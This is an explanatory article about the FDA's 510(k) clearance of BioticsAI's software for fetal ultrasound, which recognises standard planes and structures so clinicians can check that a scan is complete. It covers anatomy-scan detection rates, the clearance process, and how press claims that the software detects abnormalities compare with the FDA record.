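# BioticsAI's FDA clearance for AI prenatal ultrasound software

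## The mid-pregnancy scan and why abnormalities are missed

On 19 January 2026 the US start-up BioticsAI announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's medical device regulator, had cleared its artificial intelligence (AI) software for prenatal ultrasound. Davis (2026) wrote in the TechCrunch report *BioticsAI, Battlefield 2023, gains FDA approval for its AI-powered fetal ultrasound product* that the software "helps detect fetal abnormalities". The FDA's decision, dated 22 December 2025, is narrower. It covers software that recognises standard views of the fetus and the normal structures in them, so that a clinician can check that a scan is complete.

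The mid-pregnancy scan, or anatomy scan, is a detailed ultrasound examination of the fetus, usually done at 18 to 22 weeks. The UK's screening programme offers it between 18 weeks and 20 weeks 6 days and looks for 11 specific conditions, according to Day, Matthew and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, a randomised trial of an AI tool other than BioticsAI's.

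The sonographer performing the scan holds a probe against the pregnant woman's abdomen. The probe sends out sound waves, and the machine turns the returning echoes into a moving picture of a thin slice through the fetus. Tilting or sliding the probe changes the slice. Because the fetus may be lying in any position, the sonographer has to search for each cross-section that the guidelines require, called a standard plane or view, then freeze the picture and save it. The American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine (AIUM) publishes one set of relevant guidelines, and the International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG) publishes another. *BioticsAI* (2025), a page by the company's regulatory consultants, Innolitics, that reproduces the FDA's letter and the application summary, lists planes that follow both sets of guidelines: three of the head, three of the face, five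 of the heart, four of the abdomen, one of the thigh bone and one along the spine.

Each plane should show certain structures. The transcerebellar plane is a slice through the back of the head, and in a normal fetus it contains the cerebellum (the part of the brain that coordinates movement), the cisterna magna (a fluid-filled space behind it) and the cerebral peduncles (stalks of nerve fibre that join the upper brain to the brainstem). If one of these does not appear, either the probe is at the wrong angle or something is wrong with the brain, and the sonographer has to work out which.

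The four-chamber view is a slice across the chest at the level of the heart. According to *Why are congenital heart defects being missed?* (van Nisselrooij, Teunissen and colleagues, 2020), a good view shows both atria (the chambers that receive blood), both ventricles (the chambers that pump it out), the wall between the ventricles, the valves between the atria and ventricles, and the crux, where the walls and valves meet. Sonographers have relied on this view since the early 1990s, but as *Identification of fetal cardiac anatomy and hemodynamics* notes, it cannot rule out defects of the great arteries where they leave the heart. In transposition of the great arteries, for example, the aorta and pulmonary artery arise from the wrong ventricles, but the four chambers may look normal. ISUOG therefore added more heart views to its guideline, including views of the outflow tracts, through which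 blood leaves the ventricles.

In the trial by Day and colleagues, sonographers with backgrounds in radiography, midwifery, nursing and medicine assessed the images themselves, wrote the report and chose between routine care, a repeat scan and referral to a specialist. In the United States, a physician commonly reads the images afterwards and can judge only what the sonographer captured. If a heart defect is suspected, the next step is a fetal echocardiogram, a longer specialist ultrasound of the heart. At experienced centres it is much more sensitive than routine screening, with a sensitivity approaching 90% according to *Enhancing Fetal Cardiac Care* (Lemley, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2026).

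### How often the scan finds an anomaly

A major congenital anomaly is a structural change, present at birth, with significant medical, social or cosmetic consequences. Congenital anomalies occur in 2% to 3% of births, according to *Genetic Diagnoses Among Congenital Anomaly Cases in Europe* (Bergman, Perraud and colleagues, 2025), a study from EUROCAT, the network of registries that covers more than a quarter of European births. Euronews's report on the clearance, *AI-powered ultrasounds get medical approval. Here’s how they may revolutionise prenatal screenings* (Iraola Iribarren), gives a far lower figure for major anomalies of 23.9 per 10,000 births, or 0.24%. This is almost certainly an error for 23.9 per 1,000, which is within the 2% to 3% range. Santé publique France's *Anomalies et malformations congénitales*, which uses EUROCAT's classification, reports 342 per 10,000 births for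 2022, or one in 29. The lower figure is also hard to reconcile with EUROCAT's *Indicators 2018-2022*, which reports 0.96 deaths linked to anomalies, before or soon after birth, per 1,000 births. If only 2.39 births per 1,000 involved an anomaly, two in five of those affected would die.

The largest body of evidence on detection is Cochrane's *Accuracy of a first- and second-trimester ultrasound scan for identifying fetal anomalies*, a 2024 review of 87 studies and just over seven million fetuses. It compares three ways of screening and applies the results to a hypothetical 100,000 fetuses, of whom 1,776 have a structural anomaly.

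| Screening | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity | Anomalies found, of 1,776 | False alarms, of 98,224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One early scan (11–14 weeks) | 37.5% (31.1–44.3) | 99.9% | 665 | 79 |
| One mid-pregnancy scan (18–24 weeks) | 50.5% (38.5–62.4) | 99.8% | 896 | 205 |
| Both scans | 83.8% (74.7–90.1) | 99.9% | 1,488 | 118 |

(For both scans Cochrane's text prints 1,448, but 83.8% of 1,776 is 1,488, and only that number fits the difference of 592 that the text also gives.)

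The middle row illustrates the terms. Sensitivity is the share of affected cases that a test correctly marks as affected, here 896 of 1,776, or 50.5%. Specificity is the share of unaffected cases that it correctly marks as clear. The scan gives a false alarm for 205 of the 98,224 unaffected fetuses and clears the other 98,019, or 99.8%. A woman with an abnormal result needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of abnormal results that are correct. The scan produces 1,101 abnormal results (896 + 205), of which 896, or 81%, are correct.

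Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If anomalies were ten times rarer, a scan with the same sensitivity and specificity would find about 90 of them and still raise about 208 false alarms, so only 30% of abnormal results would be correct. The Brazilian study *Fetal structural anomalies diagnosed during the first, second and third trimesters* attributes its own low positive predictive value to this effect. By the same arithmetic, a normal scan roughly halves the chance that a fetus has an anomaly, from about 1 in 56 to about 1 in 112.

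A confidence interval shows how far chance may have shifted an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true value. The interval for the single mid-pregnancy scan is 38.5% to 62.4%, which is wide for such a large review.

This kind of interval doesn't account for bias, and there is a clear possible source of it here. Women generally entered the studies of a single mid-pregnancy scan after the first trimester, when other examinations might already have found the obvious anomalies, leaving the subtle ones. Cochrane warns that this may have lowered the 50.5% figure, rates the certainty of that figure as very low, and found no study that directly compared one scan with two. The difference between 51% and 84% is therefore not a reliable measure of the gain from adding an early scan. *Early Detection of Major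 Fetal Structural Anomalies in the First Trimester* reports that the mid-pregnancy scan finds roughly 60% to 70% of major anomalies. Detection also varies widely by the part of the body affected. In Cochrane's figures, a single mid-pregnancy scan finds 90.8% of abdominal wall anomalies but 33.3% of those in the digestive tract.

### Heart defects, and whose are found

Congenital heart defects, heart malformations present before birth, are the most common birth defects, and researchers have tracked their detection most closely. Day and colleagues report that only 50.4% of UK infants who needed heart surgery were diagnosed before birth, with wide variation between regions. Lemley and colleagues put the US figure at about 48%, using a national surgical database of infants operated on before six months of age. The analysis covered 108,512 infants at 123 centres between 2006 and mid-2023, according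 to HealthDay's *Prenatal Detection Rates of Congenital Heart Disease Increasing Over Time*. Detection ranged from 43.6% to 56.2% by region and from 13.1% to 77.1% by type of defect.

That 48% is an average over 17 years of steady improvement, so the current rate is probably higher. The American College of Cardiology's *Prenatal Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease in Infants* (2015), summarising an earlier analysis of the same database, gives 26% for 2006 and 42% for 2012. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2025), which runs the database, links much of the later progress to a 2013 guideline update that added the outflow-tract views, because detection of defects that show in those views improved relative to defects already visible in the four-chamber view. But surgical figures leave out pregnancies that ended in termination and babies who died before an operation. These cases include some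 of the most severe defects, which sonographers detect most reliably, so the figures probably understate the scan's detection rate.

Detection also depends on who the patient is. Lemley and colleagues describe a national study of two severe heart defects in which a poorer neighbourhood, Hispanic ethnicity and a rural home were each associated with a lower chance of diagnosis before birth. *The Dual Role of Neonatal Pulse Oximetry Screening and Fetal Echocardiography* reports that the same factors delayed diagnosis for those who did receive one. Local patterns differ. In southern California, Davtyan, Ostler and colleagues (2023), in *Prenatal Diagnosis Rate of Critical Congenital Heart Disease Remains Inadequate*, found that 58% of 339 infants with critical defects were diagnosed before birth, more often when the mother had health insurance or when specialists in high-risk pregnancy did the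 anatomy scan. In Illinois, researchers cited by Lemley and colleagues traced 39% of the gap between publicly and privately insured patients to whether the woman had a mid-pregnancy scan at all, and software that reads scans cannot help women who don't have one.

### Four ways to miss a defect

Even when a scan takes place, a defect can be missed in four ways. The sonographer may not capture the plane that would show it, the image may be too poor, the defect may be visible but go unnoticed, or it may be impossible to see at that stage of pregnancy. A completeness check affects each of these very differently.

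The best evidence on how much each cause contributes is the Dutch audit by van Nisselrooij and colleagues. They identified 114 infants born in 2015 and 2016 with a severe heart defect and no other anomaly. The anatomy scan had missed the defect in 58 of them. The team obtained the original images for 92 of the infants. Two experts, who did not know which defects the scan had detected, scored four heart views from 0 to 5 each and counted a total below 12 out of 20 as inadequate. Of the 45 missed defects with images, 22 (49%) had inadequate images in which the defect was not clearly visible. In 14 (31%), the defect was visible but the sonographer had not recognised it. In the remaining 9 (20%), the images were adequate and showed no abnormality.

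The 49% includes both planes the sonographer never captured and planes captured badly. In a separate count of missing planes, at least one heart view was absent from the saved images in 46.7% of missed cases, against 22.2% of detected cases. A completeness check addresses this failure directly, because an empty slot on the checklist can prompt the sonographer to go back while the patient is still on the couch. At most, such a check could have helped in 46.7% of missed cases, and the true figure is probably lower. About a quarter of routine scans of healthy fetuses in the same region also lacked a view, so gaps are common even without a defect. The absent view was also not necessarily the one that would have revealed the defect. The audit acknowledges that cause may run the other way too, since a sonographer who already suspects a defect may take more care over the images.

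The software's quality check might catch some of the poor images that lead to missed abnormalities. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, it tests whether the expected structures are present. In one Dutch case, the sonographer took the four-chamber view too close to the diaphragm, which blurred the atria and hid a defect at the centre of the heart. A check for the atria might well have prompted a second attempt. It is less clear that the attempt would have succeeded, because malformed hearts are harder to capture in standard planes. Sonographers produced inadequate heart images in 64.4% of the missed cases but in only 14.3% of their scans of normal hearts, although the two scoring systems differed. Practice seems to help a little. Each additional 100 scans a year was associated with a score about 0.6 points higher on the 20-point scale, but years of experience made no measurable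 difference.

Obesity and abdominal scar tissue in the mother can also cause poor images, according to Lemley and colleagues. The Dutch audit found no significant effect of body weight, but 54% of mothers in the missed group had a body mass index above 25, compared with 34% in the detected group. A larger sample might have settled whether weight has an effect. A prompt to retake an image has limited value if the sound waves cannot get through.

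A completeness check would miss most defects that are visible but overlooked. Coarctation, a narrowing of the aorta, accounted for nine of the missed cases with images, and in seven of them the experts could see signs that the sonographer had not recognised. These signs are typically differences in proportion, such as one side of the heart being smaller than the other or an aorta that is too narrow beside the pulmonary artery. Every structure on the checklist is present, so the scan would count as complete. In one missed transposition, however, a view that should contain three blood vessels contained two, and software that looked for the third could in principle have flagged its absence. To catch the rest, software would have to recognise abnormal findings, which is a different task from recognising normal anatomy.

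In the last group, a fifth of the misses, good images showed a normal-looking heart, so neither a person nor software could have detected the defect from them. Some of these defects probably develop later in pregnancy. The Dutch proportions may not apply to other organs. They may also not apply to the United States, because every sonographer in the audit had passed a national examination and was reassessed every two years. Where training is less strict, missing or poor images could account for a larger share of the misses.

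## What the FDA cleared and what was reported

Robhy Bustami, BioticsAI's chief executive, and Salman Khan launched the company in San Francisco in 2021, according to *AI-powered ultrasound* (2023), an interview on the blog of the start-up accelerator Startmate. In 2023 the company beat 19 other finalists to win TechCrunch's Startup Battlefield competition and its $100,000 prize, according to Yatta's *Our highlights from the TechCrunch Disrupt 2023 conference* (2023).

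### How 510(k) clearance works

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, class II covers moderate-risk products such as ultrasound machines, and class III covers the riskiest, such as pacemakers. A company normally needs premarket approval to sell a new class III device. To get it, the company must provide evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Toward standardized premarket evaluation of computer aided diagnosis/detection products*.

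Most new class II devices take a shorter route, named after section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress created the framework in 1976, and it requires manufacturers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a device, according to draft guidance from the FDA. The manufacturer names a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it.

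BioticsAI chose Sonio Detect as its predicate, a product of the Paris company Sonio that also recognises views and structures in fetal ultrasound images. The FDA first asks whether the two devices have the same intended use, then compares their technology. If the technology is also the same, the devices are equivalent. If it differs, the FDA asks whether the differences raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. If they do not, the company must still show that its device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

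The FDA (2025) published a summary of BioticsAI's application with the clearance letter. The summary lists two differences between BioticsAI's software and Sonio Detect: which makes of ultrasound machine each supports and how images get from the clinic to the company's servers. The comparison table describes both products' algorithms as "Artificial Intelligence (Computer Vision)". Very different software could fit that description, so the case for equal performance depends on BioticsAI's standalone test. Each company ran its test on its own images, and the summary does not compare the results.

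The FDA puts an equivalent device in the same class as its predicate, which for BioticsAI is class II. According to the agency's guidance, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device that fails the comparison goes into class III. Its maker can then apply for premarket approval or, if the risk is low enough, ask the FDA to create a new category for it.

The 510(k) route lets a company rely more on the predicate's safety record and less on new clinical evidence (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, *FDA Issues Guidance on Substantial Equivalence*). The predicate may itself have been cleared this way. The FDA (2024) cleared the version of Sonio Detect that BioticsAI used for comparison because it was equivalent to an earlier Sonio Detect. Neither clearance required the FDA to find that clinicians detect more abnormalities when they use the software.

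US regulations therefore forbid companies to present a clearance as an approval. Under 21 CFR 807.97, which dates from 1977, a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that creates the impression of official approval based on a 510(k) is misbranding its product. The FDA pointed out the rule in its letter to BioticsAI. The agency also enforces the rule, and *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, discusses warning letters that the FDA sent to companies over such claims.

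The rule applies to companies marketing devices, so journalists can use either word. TechCrunch's headline had "FDA approval", Iraola Iribarren's Euronews headline had "medical approval", and Digital Watch's *FDA clears AI software for fetal ultrasound* used "clears" in the title and "approval" in the text. Specialists also use "approved" loosely. Wang and colleagues, for example, count 510(k) devices among "FDA-approved products" in their subtitle. This does little harm among people who know the system, but a patient could reasonably take "approved" to mean that the FDA had found that the software improves diagnosis.

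### File K250959

The FDA received BioticsAI's application, K250959, on 31 March 2025 and cleared it on 22 December 2025, 266 days later, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The clearance letter lists a different date of receipt, 26 November 2025. This is probably when the agency received a revised version or the company's answers to its questions, because the summary published with the letter is dated even later, 2 December. The FDA stops its review clock while it waits for an applicant to reply, so the company may have spent part of the 266 days preparing its replies. Sonio Detect's review took only 77 days by the dates in its letter, but Sonio was updating a product the FDA already knew.

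BioticsAI announced the clearance on 19 January 2026, four weeks after the decision. That may explain why AI Directory's summary of a later podcast interview with Bustami dates the clearance to January.

The FDA classified the software under regulation 21 CFR 892.1550, which covers ultrasonic pulsed Doppler imaging systems. These machines measure movement, such as blood flow, from changes in the pitch of returning echoes. BioticsAI's product is included as an accessory to an ultrasound machine, so the category is a poor guide to what the software does. Two secondary codes cover ordinary echo imaging and software for managing and processing medical images. Software that marks abnormal findings comes under a separate rule.

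The indications for use are a better guide. They describe software that applies machine learning to fetal ultrasound images and single video frames. It automatically detects views and the anatomical structures within them, and helps the user verify each view's quality criteria and characteristics. Healthcare professionals may use it as a concurrent reading aid during and after image acquisition and interpretation. The indications do not mention abnormalities, malformations or diagnosis. In the rest of the summary, the word "abnormalities" appears only in descriptions of the cases the company used to test the software.

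In its application, BioticsAI calls the two products' indications "nearly identical", and most of their wording is the same. They differ mostly in what each product can handle.

| | BioticsAI | Sonio Detect |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) number | K250959 | K240406 |
| Date cleared | 22 December 2025 | 26 April 2024 |
| Predicate | Sonio Detect (K240406) | Earlier Sonio Detect (K230365) |
| Input | Still images and single frames | Images and clips |
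| Quality criteria | Software helps the user verify them | Software verifies them automatically |
| Ultrasound machines | GE | GE, Samsung, Canon, Philips |
| Stage of pregnancy | 18 to 39 weeks | 11 to 37 weeks |

Sonio Detect and BioticsAI's software handle quality criteria slightly differently. Sonio Detect checks whether an image meets standard criteria and marks any criteria it could not verify. BioticsAI's software shows which structures it found and which it did not, and the operator decides whether the view is good enough. Users can overrule either product.

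The limits on use follow from the company's testing. BioticsAI tested the software only on images from GE machines, so the clearance doesn't cover its use with other equipment, such as Samsung or Philips machines. The patients in the test were aged 18 to 44, and the summary excludes anyone younger or older. The excluded patients include a small group of women over 44, whose pregnancies carry a higher risk of chromosomal conditions.

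The summary also rules out use before 18 weeks, so BioticsAI's software cannot be used for the early scan at 11 to 14 weeks. Cochrane's review found that this scan alone detects over a third of structural anomalies, and Sonio Detect is cleared for it. BioticsAI's range extends to 39 weeks, far beyond the usual time for an anatomy scan, which gives clinics some room for late or repeat examinations. The product is for prescription use, so BioticsAI cannot sell it directly to the public.

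The database entry for BioticsAI shows that its clearance does not include a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan lists future changes to an algorithm and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. Without a plan, BioticsAI will need a new clearance if it retrains its model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's letter refers the company to guidance on which changes meet that threshold. MedTech Spectrum's *BrightHeart Secures Third FDA Clearance and PCCP Approval* reports that BrightHeart, a company specialising in fetal heart software, obtained such a plan alongside clearance for a product that checks heart views.

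Without a plan, the version on sale should stay close to the version in the FDA's file, which helps anyone judging the evidence. It also means BioticsAI will probably have to return to the agency to add other makes of machine or earlier scans. Even with a plan, a feature that marks abnormal findings would require a new application because it would change the intended use.

### The press reports against the record

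Several outlets reported the announcement within days and agreed on the software's purpose. Iraola Iribarren wrote that it works in real time, "detecting malformations and flagging issues for doctors". Data Phoenix's *BioticsAI's AI-powered fetal abnormality detection software has been cleared by the FDA* also reports the company's claim that the abnormality detection is 96% accurate. The table compares the main claims with the FDA's documents.

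| Claim | Reported by | FDA's documents |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects abnormalities | Iraola Iribarren, Data Phoenix, Digital Watch | It detects standard views and normal structures |
| It analyses images in real time | Iraola Iribarren | "Real Time? No", but clinics can send images during the scan |
| It detects abnormalities with 96% accuracy | Data Phoenix | 96.0% sensitivity for recognising 13 standard planes |
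| It saves eight minutes per patient | Iraola Iribarren | No results on time |
| The FDA process took just under three years | Davis | 266 days from receipt to decision |

The claim about abnormalities matters most, and Sonio's products show why the FDA's narrower wording is important. Sonio Detect checks the quality of a scan. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Sonio's latest ultrasound AI module* reports that the company obtained a separate clearance for Sonio Suspect, which helps clinicians identify malformations. BrightHeart also has one product for heart views and another for signs of heart defects. The FDA cleared BioticsAI's software based on a comparison with Sonio Detect, its predicate. Iraola Iribarren mentions Sonio Detect as a similar European product but doesn't identify it as the predicate.

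Iraola Iribarren gives heart and limb defects as examples of problems that the software can flag, but the outputs listed in the FDA summary are narrower. The software labels an image as showing limbs if it contains at least one of ten items, including a foot, a hand, a wrist and the thigh bone. The thigh bone is the only limb structure that it also identifies individually. A picture of one normal foot therefore gets the label, and the software has no output for the number of fingers or for whether all four limbs are present. For the heart, the software looks for structures such as the four chambers and the wall between the ventricles. It could report that it did not find one of them, but it has no output for a narrowed aorta or a hole in that wall.

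The software flags expected structures that it cannot find. A structure may be missing because of a malformation, a badly angled probe or a software error, and the software does not distinguish between these causes. Iraola Iribarren mentions this check for missing parts but also describes the software as detecting anomalies, a further step that does not appear in the FDA's documents. She also describes it as "suggesting adjustments for a clearer view", whereas the quality assessment in the FDA summary consists of checking which expected structures are present.

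The FDA summary is inconsistent about real-time analysis. Its product description says the software helps professionals perform examinations "in real-time", a phrase also used to describe Sonio Detect, but the comparison table has "No" for both products. The most likely explanation is that the two passages use the term differently. BioticsAI's software receives still images and single frames that the sonographer captures and sends. It does not follow the live video. But the sonographer can send images before the examination ends, so the results may arrive in time to capture a missing view. For a completeness check, this matters more than whether the analysis is instantaneous.

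The 96% figure probably comes from the test of plane recognition, in which the software had a sensitivity of 96.0% across 13 standard planes. This is a good result for sorting images, but it doesn't measure how often the software would detect a malformation. The match could be a coincidence, since the company may have run other tests, but the summary contains no figure for detecting abnormalities.

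Iraola Iribarren correctly attributes the eight minutes to the developers and describes them as time saved on documentation. Some saving is plausible, because the software can fill in parts of the report once the user has confirmed the findings. But the FDA summary has no timing results, and a reader cannot tell how typical an eight-minute saving would be without knowing how long the paperwork took before or who measured the time.

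The "just under three years" in Davis's TechCrunch report and the 266 days in the database can both be right. The 266 days cover only the FDA's review, starting from the day it received the application. A company may spend years before that planning, consulting the agency and collecting test images, and AI Directory's summary of the podcast says BioticsAI planned for FDA review early. Three years is a fair description of the company's whole path to clearance.

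Copies of Davis's article also differ on how much data the company used to train the software. One version gives 11,000 ultrasounds and a later one gives hundreds of thousands. The smaller number is close to the 11,186 images in the FDA summary. Those images, from 296 patients, were a test set that the company kept separate from its development data. Someone may have mistaken the test set for the training set, in which case the later version was a correction. The summary does not give the size of the training set, so the article is the only source for the larger number.

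### What the company itself described

Bustami's descriptions of the product were often closer to the FDA's documents than the headlines were. In Davis's article, he describes software that assesses image quality, checks that the anatomy is complete and generates reports, all of which appear in the FDA's file. He had emphasized completeness well before the clearance. In the 2023 Startmate interview, he said he hoped patients would ask whether their hospital used BioticsAI "to validate the completeness of their screenings". Yatta's report on that year's competition also described the aim as improving the quality, accuracy and completeness of second-trimester scans.

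The broader claim is just as old, and had been in circulation for more than two years when reporters repeated it in 2026. The Startmate article calls the product a tool to "help detect and diagnose foetal abnormalities" and quotes the founders' ambition to build "the AI diagnostics platform for reproductive health". Part of the confusion may come from mixing up what the company hopes to build with what it has permission to sell.

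According to the same interview, Bustami cited research that up to 50% of patients diagnosed with a fetal abnormality are diagnosed incorrectly. That cannot be right as printed, since in Cochrane's figures for a single mid-pregnancy scan, about four in five abnormal results are correct. The 50% is probably a garbled version of a different finding, that the scan misses about half of all anomalies. Bustami's claim that about a third of US ultrasounds fall short on quality and completeness has no source but is plausible, since in the Dutch audit by van Nisselrooij and colleagues, about a quarter of routine scans of healthy fetuses lacked at least one heart view.

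If incomplete scans are that common, software that only checks for completeness could still lead to more diagnoses. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2025), researchers who tested a similar quality-control algorithm concluded more modestly that such software could improve workflow and image quality by ensuring that examinations are complete and the expected structures are visible. Any gain in detection would be indirect, and TechCrunch's phrase "helps detect fetal abnormalities" is defensible if it refers to that indirect gain.

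## How the software turns images into a checklist and a report

Such an indirect gain depends on how well the software sorts and checks images. Suppose a sonographer using a GE machine has just frozen and saved a transcerebellar view, the slice through the back of the fetus's head.

### From the ultrasound machine to the browser

The machine stores the picture as a file in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the international standard for medical images. *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard* (Larobina, 2023) explains that each file combines the picture with metadata describing the patient, the equipment and the procedure, so nobody can separate an image from its patient by accident. Before the standard appeared in 1993, manufacturers used incompatible formats and radiologists generally read images from printed film.

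The standard also covers how machines send each other files. *DIMScern*, a paper on medical networks, describes the protocol for this, called DIMSE. According to the FDA summary, the clinic's network uses DIMSE to send the file to BioticsAI's "DICOM Adapter", the analysis runs in the cloud, and the user sees the results in a web browser. Sonio Detect, by contrast, needs an extra program on a server inside the clinic.

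BioticsAI's software analyses single frames, so it loses the movement in recorded clips. A person watching a clip of the heart can see the valves open and close, but a single frame shows them in one position.

The clearance covers only GE machines, which the file format does not explain, because DICOM works across manufacturers. In an interview for Cure's *Spotlight On* (2024), Bustami called the software "vendor-agnostic" and said it could plug into any ultrasound machine. It may be able to connect to any machine, but the harder problem is that machines process echoes differently, so a model trained on one maker's images may do worse on another's. Deuster and Khalil (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, describe such drops in performance as the norm at new hospitals and on new equipment.

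The metadata can also identify the patient, which raises a privacy concern. Larobina recommends removing personal details before images leave the institution, but a reporting tool has to return its results to the right patient's record. In the FDA summary, BioticsAI lists cybersecurity testing but does not explain how it handles these identifying details.

### Choosing an image for each plane

The software first labels the general region of the body in the picture as head, face, chest, abdomen or limbs. An image can have more than one of these labels. The transcerebellar view and the other two standard planes of the brain should get "head". The spine has no region label, although its lengthwise view is one of the 13 planes the software identifies.

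To identify the plane, the software assigns the whole image to a category, a task called classification. BioticsAI does not disclose its network's architecture in the FDA summary, so an account of how such software usually works has to come from open research. Most deep learning in obstetrics uses convolutional networks, according to Deuster and Khalil. These pass small filters across an image to detect edges and textures, then combine them into larger shapes. *Towards Reliable Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) traces the approach from SonoNet, a 2017 network that recognised standard planes in real time, to recent foundation models. These models learn general features from large image collections before researchers adapt them to a particular task.

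Barrientos, Du and Dvornek compared seven networks on this task in *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification* (2026). They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and fed it through an encoder, the part of a network that condenses a picture into a list of numbers. A final layer turned those numbers into a raw score for each of six categories: abdomen, brain, thigh bone, chest, the mother's cervix and "other".

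A formula called softmax converts raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the total. Suppose a network gives our image raw scores for the three brain planes of 4 (transcerebellar), 2 (transthalamic) and 1 (transventricular). Raising e to these scores gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the confidence scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 after rounding.

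During training, the network learns from images that experts have labelled. The penalty for each image is the negative logarithm of the confidence score for the correct label. For the example image, the penalty is 0.17 if the correct label is transcerebellar and 2.17 if it is transthalamic. Training adjusts the network more strongly in the second case to correct the mistake.

Barrientos and colleagues trained all seven networks on Spanish images, then tested them on other Spanish images and on 450 images from African patients. The best fully retrained model, USFM, classified about 95% of images correctly in the Spanish test and 96% in the African one. Another model, FetalCLIP, reached 93% and 98% when the researchers trained only its final layer, but 84% and 61% when they retrained the whole network. The African test was easier in one respect because it contained only four of the six categories,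 which may explain why some scores were higher on it. Both versions of FetalCLIP had the same architecture despite their different scores, so knowing BioticsAI's architecture would not be enough to judge how well its software performs.

BioticsAI's task is also harder in one way, because its software must tell the three brain planes apart, whereas Barrientos and colleagues put all brain images in one category. Abdominal and four-chamber heart views show clearly different anatomy, but the brain planes look alike, as *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability* (2025) points out. The planes are also close together, according to *WASP* (2026), a paper on matching ultrasound with magnetic resonance images. The transventricular plane crosses the upper part of the brain's fluid-filled lateral ventricles. The transthalamic plane is slightly lower and shows the thalami,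 a pair of structures deep in the brain. The transcerebellar plane tilts towards the back of the head and includes the cerebellum and cisterna magna.

For each of its 13 planes, BioticsAI's software outputs the image with the highest confidence score. The company's test set averaged about 38 images per patient, so the software has many images to choose from. If the sonographer saved four attempts at the transcerebellar view, the highest-scoring one goes into that slot on the checklist.

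One image will always have the highest score for a plane, even if the sonographer never captured that plane, so the software needs a minimum score below which it leaves the slot empty. BioticsAI mentions "operating points" that it set before the test. These probably include such cut-offs, but the company does not publish their values.

A high confidence score does not necessarily mean a good image. *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* (Day, Venturini and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool that uses one network to identify the plane and another to score the image's quality. BioticsAI's software assesses quality by checking which structures are visible, and the company describes no separate quality score.

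A confidence score is not a reliable probability either. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, warn that on images unlike the training data, a score of 0.98 may correspond to an accuracy below 80%. Inflated scores do little harm when the software ranks several images of the same plane, provided they are all inflated similarly. They matter more at the cut-off, where an inflated score could put the wrong image in a slot that should have stayed empty.

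### Finding structures in the image

After identifying the plane, the software labels the structures in the image. BioticsAI does this with a segmentation model, which assigns individual pixels to structures, producing a map in which one patch is the cerebellum and another the cisterna magna.

Segmentation is difficult in ultrasound because neighbouring tissues have similar shades of grey, speckle makes the picture grainy, and a single frame may show only part of a structure (Turan Özsoy, Urtekin and colleagues, 2026, *FetalSegNet*).

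BioticsAI refers to a "segmentation head", the final part of a network, which outlines structures in the image. Some networks have several heads. *Hybrid State–Space and Vision Transformer Framework for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* describes a shared network that feeds separate heads for identifying the plane, outlining structures and taking measurements. Training on all three tasks helps the shared part learn anatomy instead of superficial texture. BioticsAI's software may work similarly, but the company does not say whether its plane and structure models share a network.

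The software then turns the segmentation into a list of structures found and not found, using a filter to remove labels that do not belong in the plane. In a transcerebellar image, the filter allows the cerebellum, the cisterna magna and the cerebral peduncles. If the segmentation has mislabeled a dark patch in the head as the stomach, the filter should discard that label.

If the filter relies on the software's own choice of plane, an image wrongly classified as transthalamic could lose a correct cerebellum label, and the software would check for the thalami instead. *Structure-Augmented Standard Plane Detection with Temporal Aggregation in Blind-Sweep Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) proposes the reverse, using the structures in the picture to help identify the plane.

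BioticsAI's list of permitted combinations contains 47 structures. One of them, the cavum septi pellucidi, is a fluid-filled space in the midline of the brain. The product description gives it as an example of a structure found in the transcerebellar plane, but the list assigns it only to the other two brain planes. A clinic could not tell from the summary whether a transcerebellar image that doesn't show this space would trigger a warning.

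The 13 planes and 47 structures make 60 items, fewer than the "over 90" views and structures that Bustami mentioned to Cure in 2024. In *Performance of AI for Automatic Detection and Localization of Fetal Ultrasound Views*, Morisset, Amabile and colleagues (2026) tested software from Sonio, not yet cleared by the FDA, that has a much longer checklist. It covers 41 planes in the second and third trimesters and recognises 76 structures, including 40 in the chest and heart, compared with BioticsAI's 16 in that area.

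### What green, red and yellow mean

The browser shows the results in three colours. Green means the software found the plane or structure. Red means it did not find an item it is designed to detect. Yellow marks an item it does not yet support, so the clinician has to check that item without the software.

Yellow therefore indicates a gap in the product, and there is no colour for uncertainty about a particular image. If the cisterna magna is faint and its score falls close to the cut-off, the result is still green or red, so a user cannot tell from the colour that the score was close.

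Suppose the software correctly identifies the example image as transcerebellar and marks the cerebellum and cerebral peduncles green, but the cisterna magna red. There are three possible explanations:

- **Poor angle.** The slice may have missed the space, in which case the sonographer can tilt the probe and save another image.
- **Software error.** The space may be plainly visible to a person, in which case the user can change "not found" to "found".
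- **Abnormality.** The space may really be absent. In open spina bifida, for example, the back of the brain often sinks towards the neck and fills it.

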